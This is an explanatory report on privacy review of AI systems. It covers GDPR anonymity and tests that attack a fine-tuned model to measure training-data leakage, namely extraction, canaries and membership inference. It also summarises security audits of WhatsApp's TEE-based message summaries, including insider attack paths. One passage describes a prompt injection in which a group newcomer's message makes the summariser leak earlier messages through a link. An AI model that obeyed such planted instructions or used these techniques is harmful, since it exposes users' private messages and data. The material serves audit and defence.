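A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data about the people in its training set is "insignificant" for every person. This applies both to extracting the data directly from the model and to obtaining it by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If the shop's chats came from 50,000 customers and the model readily gives out one customer's phone number, the model is not anonymous,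 even if the other 49,999 customers' data is safe.

Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public. They also look at how the developer chose and filtered the training data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. Filtering the model's answers helps meet the second condition but may not help meet the first, because someone with direct access to the model can bypass the filter.

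The board also wants regulators to look at audits, code reviews and the scope, frequency and quality of attack tests. The tests could include attempts to extract training text, reconstruct records or find out whether a person's record was in the training set. A model that resists well-known attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

A regulator should ideally find the data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, along with the data protection officer's advice, the threat model and the test results. The records should also show who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If the regulator can't confirm that the measures worked, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A one-page certificate from a hired reviewer therefore gives the company very little protection on its own.

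The shop also has to consider its supplier's conduct. If the rented model retains personal data, regulators should ask whether the shop appropriately checked that the supplier had not developed it unlawfully. The shop could ask where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The board says that earlier unlawful training should not affect the later use of a model that really is anonymous. This gives suppliers a strong incentive to claim anonymity, so the shop should ask for the test reports behind the claim.

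### Changes during 2026

The EDPB's 2024 opinion relies partly on older guidance about anonymous data, which the board is now replacing. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft of July 7 takes a "relative" approach, under which the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The shop might replace customers' names with codes before sending messages to its supplier, and argue that the supplier can't identify anyone. The shop would still hold personal data, because it has the key to the codes. The argument may not help the supplier much either. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* (2026) finds the draft less helpful for processors, and reports that it requires more evidence from anyone relying on a legal ban on re-identification, so a contract clause forbidding the supplier to identify customers may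 not be enough. The draft was open for comment until October 30.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed recognising the development and use of AI as a legitimate interest, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. It also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. They kept the existing definition but accepted new provisions on AI training, including the use of sensitive data with safeguards, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The campaign group noyb (2026) objects that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". Negotiations on a final law can't begin until the European Parliament settles its position, so a reviewer should apply the current GDPR and note which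 conclusions the reform could alter.

Changes to the AI Act, a separate law, are further along. Member states gave them final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes allow companies to process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The shop might use this provision to check whether its assistant treats customers with foreign names worse. The reviewer would then have another copy of personal data to trace, with its own purpose and deletion date.

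### Checking the documents against the running service

Contracts, diagrams and DPIAs describe what people meant to build, so a reviewer who reads only these documents can miss what the system actually does. For example, someone may have switched on detailed logging to fix a fault in May and forgotten about it, and a diagram from April would not show the change.

A reviewer can check how the running service handles data by sampling completed prompts, log dates and deletions. A larger sample is more likely to catch rare problems. If a share p of all prompts contained unnecessary health data, the chance of finding none in 60 randomly chosen prompts would be (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.05, so even if all 60 are clean, as many as one prompt in 20 could still have the problem. With 300 clean prompts, that share drops to about one in 100. Automatic searches can cover far more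 prompts, but they detect only known patterns.

Sampling real conversations exposes customers' data to another person. The reviewer can often avoid this by using invented customers or by asking for counts instead of text. For example, the number of log entries older than 30 days shows whether deletion works without revealing what anyone wrote. If the reviewer needs real messages, a shop employee can remove the names first while the reviewer watches.

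Reviewers still need the documents, because a sample can't show why the shop holds the data or whether it had the right to collect it. A server may store customers' letters exactly as its engineers intended, but without a legal basis. The shop can test its own settings, but it usually has to accept the supplier's written assurances about what happens after the supplier receives a prompt. To find out whether the trained model will repeat an old support chat, someone has to try to extract one.

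## Privacy review as an attack on the trained model

The reviewer's map of the furniture shop's data may be accurate but still omit the copy of a customer's phone number inside the model. Training on the old support chats adjusts the numerical settings that the model uses to predict the next token, without saving the chats as a file. The adjustment is sometimes so precise that the model can complete a phone number from the words before it, which researchers call memorisation. Nobody decided to keep this copy, so contracts and diagrams don't include it. Some privacy specialists therefore argue that a reviewer has to attack the model to find out what it leaks.

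Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model produced the rest of the number, although it was much too small to have stored all the articles. The researchers had stopped training when the model did best on unseen text, so overlong training was not the cause.

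### Extraction

In an extraction test, the reviewer gives the model the beginning of a training record and checks whether it produces the rest. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit from Meta that automates this and other privacy attacks. The shop's reviewer could use the same method.

1. Pick a few thousand chats at random from the training file, and add those that contain phone numbers, addresses or health details.
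2. Take 50 tokens from each chat as the prompt and the next 50 as the target.
3. Send the prompts to the model with the retrieval store, the memory and the output filter switched off, so that any match comes from the model itself.
4. Compare each reply with its target under a rule fixed in advance. A strict rule demands identical text, while a looser one accepts a long enough shared sequence of tokens.
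5. Send the same prompts to the rented model as it was before the shop's extra training. If that model also produces the target, the text is easy to guess or the supplier had it already.

Melis and colleagues tested Pythia-12B, an openly available model, on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. When the model always chose the most likely next token, 4.9% of its replies contained the exact target, and 6.5% matched under a looser rule. When it chose at random among the 40 most likely tokens, as chatbots often do, these rates fell to 2% and 3%.

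As with prompt injection, an attacker can try again, so the lower rates understate the risk. The toolkit multiplies the probabilities of the target's tokens to get the chance that one attempt produces the whole target. For 6.8% of the emails, that chance was above 1%. At 1%, an attacker needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance. A script can make that many attempts in minutes.

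A 50-token matching rule misses a reply that reproduces only a customer's phone number, even though that reply leaks the number. The shop's reviewer should therefore also search all the replies for every phone number in the training file, and ignore matches that contain only "kind regards" or the shop's opening hours.

### Planted records

Extraction can miss memorised text if the reviewer doesn't find the right prompt. A more sensitive test uses canaries, which are invented records with random content that the developer adds to the training data. The shop could plant the sentence "My collection code is", followed by six random digits. It would plant some codes once and others 10 or 100 times, then train a test model with exactly the settings planned for the final one. The reviewer has the model calculate the probability of each of the million possible codes and ranks them from most to least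 likely. Carlini and colleagues define the canary's exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

A code that ranks first among a million has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1) ≈ 19.9 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10 bits. A code the model has never seen can land anywhere in the ranking, so its exposure is below 1 about half the time. Every additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

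A top rank doesn't mean the model will output the code. In one experiment, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion possibilities, but the model's most probable first digit was wrong. An attacker who knew the first few digits, or used a cleverer search, could still have recovered the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in the data for a model's extra training, therefore measures exposure and recovery separately.

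Google used canaries to test Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues inserted random word sequences into the training data between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the model on a billion sequences. The model showed no measurable memorisation of the rarest canaries. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached about 10, far too low for extraction. But a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs had completely memorised a canary after four insertions. The shop's file of chats is also small, so the shop can learn little from Google's result.

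Models with nearly the same accuracy can memorise very different amounts, depending on their training settings. The shop can therefore use canaries to choose between settings before it trains the final model. In the experiments, common precautions such as stopping training early did not prevent memorisation. Only training with differential privacy eliminated it, but it made the models somewhat less accurate.

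But the shop has already trained its model, so planting canaries would mean training another. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings already in the data, such as shortened web links and the hashes that software computes to identify files. Anyone who knows how such a string was generated can produce others that were equally likely to appear and rank the real one against them.

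The tests used open models whose training data is public, with 100 identifiers from each collection of text and 127 generated alternatives for each identifier. If a model was not trained on a collection, the real identifiers' ranks among their alternatives should be spread evenly. In all 31 tests on collections the models had trained on, the spread was so uneven that chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. None of the seven tests on other collections reached that threshold, though seven are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1%. The alternatives must match the originals' format exactly, since even a difference in capital letters produced false alarms.

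The shop might use random discount codes from its old chats in this way. Consecutive order numbers wouldn't work, because they are not random. A positive result would show that the model retains traces of the chats, but not that a stranger could extract a particular code.

### Membership inference

A model can also reveal that a record was in its training data without reproducing any of the record, and membership inference tests for this kind of leak. Suppose the shop had trained a model only on letters from customers who returned goods late because of illness. Anyone who could confirm that a neighbour's letter was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had been ill.

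1. Before training, the shop sets aside the chats of some randomly chosen customers and never trains on them.
2. The reviewer calculates how much more probable each chat is under the trained model than under the model before the shop's extra training. Without this comparison, the score would mostly reflect how ordinary the text is.
3. The reviewer sets a threshold that only 1% of the held-back chats exceed. This is the false-positive rate.
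4. The true-positive rate is the share of training chats that exceed the same threshold.

Average accuracy is a poor summary of a membership inference attack. One attack might have a 55% chance of being right about each record. Another might be certain about one record in ten and guess the rest, which also gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Only the second reveals with confidence whether anyone's record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

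*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents a test for whether a document was in a model's training data. The test splits long documents into passages, combines several scores for each passage, and gives extra weight to the few passages with strong evidence. It then compares the document's score with those of documents known to be outside the training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 15.6% of the scientific papers in the original training data of a Pythia model and 15.2% of the synthetic texts used in ten rounds of extra training.

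The same test identified 53% of medical questions and answers after only two rounds of extra training on 89,732 records. Of the three cases, this one is most like the shop's training on support chats, so the shop should take the risk seriously. But the attack would often flag people who weren't in the data. If an attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data, the attack flags about 53 of those 100 and 99 of the others.

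Niu and colleagues also test whole collections and try to identify which items the model trained on. With collections of 100 papers, half of which the model had trained on, the collection test detected training data every time, but the method could identify fewer than 10% of the training papers. For the medical records, it could identify about 75%. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the identifications were wrong on average. This error rate depends on suitable comparison records, and it rose above 10% in one setting when the researchers used too many with long answers.

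### Testing a differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

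Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

A reviewer can use membership inference to check such a claim. Let S be all the trained models for which the attack would answer "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition therefore gives

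TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and so ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln(10) ≈ 2.3. A supplier that promised ε = 1 would have broken its promise, because that guarantee allows a true-positive rate of at most 2.7% at this false-positive rate.

These rates come from samples, so the reviewer has to allow for sampling error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training chats and 10 of 1,000 held-back chats exceed a threshold that the reviewer fixed using other records. With 95% confidence intervals, the true-positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false-positive rate as high as 1.8%, so the reviewer can conclude only that ε is at least ln(8.2 / 1.8) ≈ 1.5. If the counts were 10 of 100 and 1 of 100, the intervals would overlap and the audit would give no lower bound on ε above zero. The calculation also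 assumes independent results, which may not hold when one model has trained on all the test records together. PrivacyGuard includes a separate method for that case.

Melis and colleagues show how much the estimated privacy loss, ε, depends on the attack. They trained eight image classifiers, attacked one and used the other seven for comparison. The estimate was 2.37 when the attacker could compare models trained with and without each image, but 1.11 when the attacker had only models trained without it. A low estimate can therefore mean that the attack was weak. PrivacyGuard's final "empirical epsilon" is the upper end of a confidence interval, which is useful as a warning, but a reviewer who wants to prove that a guarantee is false needs the lower end.

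Natural identifiers can make the check more informative. If the attacker has to pick the real identifier from c candidates, a guarantee of ε (with δ = 0) limits the success rate to e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε). For ε = 5, this is 99.3% with two candidates and 83% with 32, so a perfect attacker could easily disprove the guarantee with 32 candidates but hardly with two. Rossi and colleagues confirmed this on models they trained with differential privacy on 197 identifiers. More candidates gave better estimates when the guarantee was weak, while fewer worked better when it was strong.

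The reviewer should also ask what counts as one record. If the supplier protects each message separately and a customer wrote ten, the factor for all ten together can grow from e^ε to e^(10ε). With ε = 1, e^(10ε) is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

### Auditing without another training run

If the shop forgot to hold back any chats, its reviewer might compare the old chats with some from this year. The new ones mention new products and delivery problems, so a program could separate the two groups without using the model. The reviewer would mistake this difference for a leak.

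*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such differences. Its method first estimates, from each record's content alone, how likely it is to be a training record. A correct guess about a record that is easy to recognise from its content is weak evidence of a leak, so the method randomly discards most such guesses and uses the rest to calculate the leak.

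One test of this method used GPT-2-small, an old language model, after extra training on Wikipedia articles, with computer-generated text as the unseen records. μ measures how far apart an attacker's scores are with and without a record in the training data. Late in training, the uncorrected estimate of μ was 1.86, which corresponds to identifying about 32% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate. The most cautious corrected estimate was 0.67, or about 5%. Most of the apparent leak could have come from differences between real and generated text. The corrected estimate was 0.17 much earlier in training, which suggests that the model leaked more as training went on.

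Sometimes no correction is possible. When Cebere and colleagues compared the Enron emails with a collection of spam, simple classifiers could tell the two apart almost perfectly, and the corrected estimate fell to zero. The audit could not detect a leak in this case, so there may still have been one.

Training and test records can also be too similar. In a set of wildlife photographs, some test images were nearly identical to training images because the camera had taken them moments apart. An attack can't tell such pairs apart, so an audit may find little leakage even if the model has memorised its data. Two chats from one customer about the same broken chair may be just as similar, so when the shop holds back chats for testing, it should hold back all of a customer's chats together.

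### Whether a score can prove that a record was used

A customer might ask whether the model supplier trained on a letter she posted online. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership score can establish this for a large commercial model. The score would be convincing only if the attack that produced it rarely flagged text the model wasn't trained on. Measuring that error rate would require training the same model without the letter, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this.

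Substitutes for this missing model have problems. Texts published after the training date differ from the training texts in topic and style. Unpublished drafts seem better, but publishing a text changes what other people write. For example, a model that had never seen a Harry Potter book would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an alternative the author might have chosen, because so many other pages mention it.

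Later work adds to these doubts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which "blind" methods, which never consult the model, beat published attacks on the same benchmarks. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that a developer can make the scores unstable by paraphrasing the training text. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that a positive score may come from similar records. If ten customers copied a complaint letter from the same consumer website, a high score for one letter could be due to the other nine.

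Other researchers report successful attacks on commercial models that return only text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gives a model the opening of a document, collects many continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real ending. The paper reports that newer OpenAI models were harder to attack, and acknowledges that date differences may affect some of its benchmarks. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reports an average true-positive rate of 42% at a 5% false-positive rate on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. Outsiders can't fully check such results without the companies' training records.

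The best evidence comes from an experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) that avoids most of these problems. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, they repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They could then compare their model with the developer's released model, which was trained on the same sequence without the insertions. Outsiders normally lack such a comparison.

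Even with this ideal comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, at a 1% false-positive rate. If 5% of the suspected documents had been in the training data, only 17% of the accusations would be correct. The inserted scientific papers also taught the model about their field, which improved its results on papers it had never seen by more than the extra gain from including a particular paper. An investigator without well-matched unseen papers to compare against would mostly measure that general improvement.

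The evidence was much stronger for groups and repeated documents. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. The attack identified 79% of papers that appeared eight times. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of text, short posts from question-and-answer sites were also easier to identify than long papers, and the attack identified 52% of them after a single appearance. A shop with thousands of short, formulaic chats may face a similar risk.

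Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about single documents and closed models, and a hired reviewer should not use a score to certify that a supplier used the customer's letter. They accept long verbatim extracts, watermarks (hidden statistical patterns) and random canaries as better evidence. If someone picks a canary at random from N candidates and it can't influence the training data in any other way, the chance that it ranks among the top k by luck is at most k/N. The shop's own review is easier because the shop knows which chats it used and only wants to measure how much the model reveals about them.

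### What the reviewer needs

| Test | What the developer must provide | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The training file, the model without its output filter, and enough requests for repeated attempts | Another prompt or more attempts might produce the text |
| Canaries | A chance to plant them before training, the final training settings, and token probabilities | The model may memorise real letters more easily than the canaries |
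| Natural identifiers | Identifiers from the training file, the rule that generated them, and token probabilities | The model may still have memorised ordinary sentences |
| Membership inference | Used and held-back records, token probabilities, and the model before extra training | A stronger attack might work, and a low average may hide a few exposed people |
| Differential privacy audit | The claimed ε and δ, the definition of a record, and the results of a membership test | The true ε may be far above the audit's lower bound |

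Token probabilities may be the hardest thing for the shop to get, because it rents its model and the supplier's interface may return only text. Without them, the reviewer could still try extraction but couldn't calculate exposure or run most of the membership tests. The shop should settle this with the supplier before the next round of training, when it can also plant canaries and set some customers' chats aside.

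## Privacy review as a check of code and hardware: WhatsApp's message summaries

The furniture shop's model supplier may promise that its staff can't read customers' prompts, but neither the contract nor an extraction test would reveal an engineer there copying the prompts as they arrive.

Another approach is to build the service so that outsiders can verify such a promise. Before a user's device sends any data, it should receive evidence of exactly which program will handle the data, and researchers should be able to inspect that program. The reviewer then looks for a way to break each promise on the running system.

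The best-documented example is Private Processing, which Meta built so that WhatsApp could summarise unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a conversation can read them. But large language models often need more computing power than a phone has, and they can't summarise text while it is encrypted. Meta therefore wanted to process the messages on its own servers without being able to read them.

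Meta announced the system in April 2025 and had two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, examine it before launch. Trail of Bits reported its work in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

### A computer that hides data from its owner

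Private Processing runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas of a computer meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. Data centres often run several virtual machines (simulated computers) on one physical server. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. On the AMD processors that Meta uses, a small secure processor manages a separate encryption key for each protected virtual machine, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data.

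This would achieve nothing if Meta could put a spying program inside the protected machine. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the code that is running, is meant to prevent that.

1. When the protected machine starts, the secure processor records a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Engineers call this the measurement.
2. The software creates a private and a public key for encrypted connections, and passes a hash of the public key to the secure processor.
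3. The secure processor puts both hashes in a report and signs it with a key unique to that chip. A certificate from AMD confirms that the key belongs to a genuine AMD processor.
4. The phone checks the signatures. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed the same measurement and listed it in a public log.
5. If everything matches, the phone sends the data in a form that only the protected machine can decrypt. Otherwise it closes the connection.

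Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is harmless. Meta therefore promised to publish the software images corresponding to the logged measurements so that researchers could search them for malicious code.

### One message from the phone to the summary

Suppose a woman has 80 unread messages in a family group and taps the button for a summary. Her phone collects the text and the senders' display names, and adds a random identifier and her country setting. It leaves out photos and any messages that have already disappeared.

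The phone also needs an anonymous credential, a token showing that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one. Meta gives each user a limited number of tokens a day, which stops anyone from flooding the service. The phone fetches tokens in advance so that Meta can't easily match the time it issued a token with the time of the request.

The request then goes to a relay run by Fastly, another infrastructure company. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but not the messages. It forwards the request, without the address, to a gateway at Meta, which removes one layer of encryption. The messages are still encrypted between the phone and the protected machine, so the gateway can't read them either.

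The orchestrator is the first program that has access to readable text. It runs in a TEE, and the phone has already checked its attestation. The orchestrator then checks the attestations of two more protected machines, each with an Nvidia graphics processor. Meta's openly available model Llama 3 8B writes the summary on one machine, and a second model on the other checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. The summary returns to the phone by the same route.

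After that, there should be no stored messages to delete, because the programs hold messages only in memory while they work. The hardware also creates new memory keys whenever a protected machine restarts, and the new keys could not decrypt a copy of the encrypted memory made earlier.

### Seven promises and NCC Group's verdicts

Meta asked NCC Group to assess seven assurances. The verdicts assume that Meta properly repaired the flaws the firm had found.

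| Assurance | What Meta promised | What NCC Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| User control | Only the user can start the sharing of messages | The code of both phone apps confirmed this |
| Privacy | Meta can't read the data, even with administrator rights or physical access | The software protects it, but some risk remains from hardware attacks and from the size of encrypted messages |
| Statelessness and forward security | A break-in today reveals nothing from earlier requests | The service keeps no user data after processing |
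| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one chosen user without attacking the whole service | This holds if Meta does not collude with a partner such as Fastly or Cloudflare |
| Purpose limitation | Nobody can extract the data for another use | The code review found no way round this |
| Enforceable guarantees | If the system departs from its design, the phone sends no data | This depends on AMD and Nvidia technology that is fairly new and has had flaws |
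| Verifiable transparency | Independent researchers can check the other promises | Full verification would need open source code and attestation for every file |

These promises are specific enough for a reviewer to test, unlike "only authorised staff have access". The furniture shop could ask its supplier to be equally precise. A promise that nobody reads prompts might become "no employee can open a prompt, including one who administers the server", and a tester could then sign in as an administrator and try to open one.

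Even if the promise of user control holds, that control belongs to the person who taps the button, not to her relatives who wrote the 80 messages. Meta points to a separate setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, for keeping sensitive chats out of AI features. Reviewers can't tell whether that is enough by checking the code, so they also need to ask about purpose and necessity, as they would in a data-flow review.

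### What each firm examined

Both firms had far more access than an outside researcher would have. Trail of Bits spent two of its 12 engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. It later spent five more engineer-days on fix reviews, in which testers check whether repairs work. NCC Group's total includes its retests.

| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Six consultants and 12 engineer-weeks, in February 2025 | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, by specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI |
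| Access | Source code, documents and protected machines on Meta's internal network | Source code, design documents and development versions of the service |
| Main methods | Reading code and settings, running the machines under altered hypervisors, and sending automated malformed input | Mostly reading code, with some tests of running software |
| Exclusions | Physical attacks, prompt injection, planned features such as log filtering, partners' software, and a full analysis of the Llama software | Partners' services and key management, code libraries from elsewhere, and any deep study of supply-chain attacks |
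| Findings | 28, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational | 21, of which three were medium risk, 14 low and four informational |

NCC Group's lack of high ratings doesn't show that it examined a safer system, because the two firms score flaws differently. Trail of Bits rates a flaw's severity separately from the difficulty of exploiting it, while NCC Group combines the two in a single score. For example, both firms found that the phone accepted the firmware version without verifying it. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high in severity and high in difficulty. NCC Group rated it high in impact but low in exploitability, which made it a low risk overall. A manager who reads only the headline ratings could react very differently to the same flaw depending on the report.

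Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection from its review, but NCC Group examined it and found an attack on group chats. Someone who joins a group late can't see the earlier messages, but the model may summarise them together with the newcomer's own. The newcomer could post a message telling the model to add a web link to the summary, with the earlier messages copied into the link's address. Anyone who tapped the link would send those messages to the newcomer's server. Meta responded by making links in summaries unclickable. The model has no tools for sending emails or opening web pages, so the damage from a successful injection is otherwise limited to a misleading summary.

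NCC Group also examined the filter that controls which log entries may leave a protected machine. The filter passed any line that contained an approved label, wherever it appeared. If the approved label had been "ALLOWED_TAG", a line marked "DEFINITELY_NOT_ALLOWED_TAG" would have passed. The labels in use had square brackets around them, which prevented this, but the code did not require the brackets until Meta added a check.

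Meta paid for both reviews, so they are second-party tests. For many of the flaws, the reports include the faulty code or the commands that trigger them. But Hess and colleagues also write that they found no sign that Meta had access to user data during processing, and readers who can't see the code have to rely on the testers' skill and honesty for that finding.

### Four flaws behind a valid attestation

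Private Processing is supposed to keep out Meta's own staff, so Trail of Bits treated a Meta engineer with access to the servers as a possible attacker. Four of its high-severity findings describe ways such a person could have read messages while the phone's checks still passed.

The first involved settings that the protected machine loaded from a virtual disk after the hardware had measured its software. The host computer supplied this disk, and one file on it set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes the system load a chosen file of code before a program runs. An engineer could have put a malicious program on the disk, named it evil.json so that the machine would copy it along with legitimate files, and used LD_PRELOAD to run it. The measurement didn't cover the disk, so the attestation would have stayed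 valid while the program copied users' messages into the logs.

This would have broken the promises of privacy and purpose limitation. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

A similar gap affected ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs that the operating system runs to set up a device. The hypervisor supplied these tables, and the measurement did not cover them. The testers invented a device whose setup program wrote a number of their choice into the protected machine's memory, and they found the number there after starting the machine. An attacker could have used the same method to read messages or encryption keys.

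The phone would have sent its data to a machine that someone had tampered with, which would have broken the promise of privacy again, along with the promise of enforceable guarantees. Meta replaced the program that starts the machine with one that compares the tables with an expected hash, and that hash is now part of the measurement.

The third flaw concerned the secure processor's firmware, the built-in software that AMD updates when someone finds a weakness. The phone required a minimum firmware version but took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware writes. An attacker who controlled an old, vulnerable version could have made it report the newest number. The phone now checks that the reported version matches the one in AMD's certificate for the chip's key. Old firmware can't pass this check by reporting a newer version because it can't produce that version's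 key. Before the repair, the phone could have accepted a machine that failed Meta's own minimum standard, which again breaks the promise of enforceable guarantees.

In the fourth case, an attacker could have replayed an old attestation report, because nothing tied it to a particular connection. Someone who broke into a protected machine once and stole its private key could have kept presenting the same report from an ordinary computer. Physical attacks on chips are often unreliable and easy to notice in a working data centre, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once can carry one out in a laboratory. The flaw would have compromised the privacy of later messages, though forward security would still have protected earlier ones. The phone now sends a new random number with each connection and accepts only a report that incorporates it.

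In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026), Trail of Bits warns that an attacker could have run the fake server "anywhere in the world". Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the phone also encrypts each request for Meta's gateway, so an attacker would have had to compromise part of Meta's infrastructure too to intercept requests this way. That would have made an attack harder for a stranger, but not necessarily for the Meta insiders the system was meant to keep out.

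In other cases, the system kept running after a check failed. In one test, Trail of Bits altered a file so that it no longer matched its registered hash. The checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. NCC Group found that the phone's code verified Cloudflare's signed proof when it received one but continued if the proof was missing.

For such cases, Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which means deliberately supplying wrong or missing input and confirming that the system refuses it. The penetration tester's direct request to the furniture shop's mail program was a negative test.

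### A token that could have identified its user

Another group of flaws threatened non-targetability. Meta's servers must be able to verify a token without identifying its owner, so the phone disguises the token while Meta approves it.

The method uses points on an elliptic curve, which computers can add and multiply by whole numbers. Meta has a secret number k and publishes Y = k·G, where G is a fixed public point. Computing k from Y would take far too long to be practical.

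1. The phone picks a random token x and converts it into a point H(x). It picks a second random number r and sends Meta the disguised point H(x) + r·G.
2. Meta multiplies what it receives by k and returns k·H(x) + k·r·G.
3. The phone subtracts r·Y, which equals k·r·G, and is left with k·H(x).
4. Later, the phone sends x through the relay with a hash calculated from x and k·H(x). Meta calculates the same hash itself and accepts the token if the two match.

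Meta never saw x when it approved the token, and the random r hid H(x), so Meta can't connect the approval with the later request. But the phone couldn't check the answer in step 2. A Meta engineer could have returned a random point to one chosen user and correct answers to everyone else. That user's token would later fail, revealing who had sent the request. The engineer could then direct the request to a machine he had already compromised.

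The engineer could also have given the target a unique public key and recognised the tokens made with it. Meta now sends a mathematical proof that it used the right secret number, and the phone rejects the token if the proof fails. Fastly distributes the public keys, which makes it harder for Meta to give one user a different key.

Even with these repairs, encryption doesn't hide a message's length. Someone who tampered with the model could train it to write unusually long summaries whenever a certain word appeared, then watch the network for long replies. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommend padding messages to a few standard sizes, using a method that adds about 12% to their length on average.

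### What users still have to trust

As of August 2025, outsiders could not rebuild the protected machine's software from public source code and confirm that the result was the same. They could examine the finished program, but changing a single instruction might be enough to hide a back door in it.

Hess and colleagues give the example of an engineer who alters the startup program so that it compares only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. The program would behave normally in tests. The engineer could then get a malicious file past the check by trying about 2^32 (4.3 billion) versions of it, which a computer can manage. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2^256 attempts, which is impossible in practice.

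Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each component comes from. This makes such a change harder to hide from colleagues, but it doesn't let outsiders repeat the build. In April 2026, Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge.

Meta shows the files containing the model's weights and instructions only to reviewers who have signed non-disclosure agreements, although anyone can see the files' hashes. NCC Group suggests depositing copies of the files with a third party so that an investigator could later establish exactly what the service had been running.

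Users also depend on Fastly and Cloudflare not to collude with Meta. Both companies have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, and Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that the main deterrent is the damage to the companies' reputations if they were caught. At the time of the review, the entries in Cloudflare's log did not form a cryptographic chain. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could therefore show two researchers different histories, and the researchers would have to compare every entry to notice.

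The hardware makers are harder to check. AMD keeps secrets that let it derive every chip's signing key, and academics have cheaply extracted such a key by disturbing a processor's power supply. When the reviews began, the phone accepted a key from any AMD chip, including compromised ones whose keys were already online. Meta now publishes a log of the chips it uses, but outsiders can't use it to confirm that those chips are in Meta's data centres and haven't been tampered with.

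The WhatsApp app performs all the checks for the user, and its source code isn't public. A researcher can reverse-engineer the app to see what it does, but few users could.

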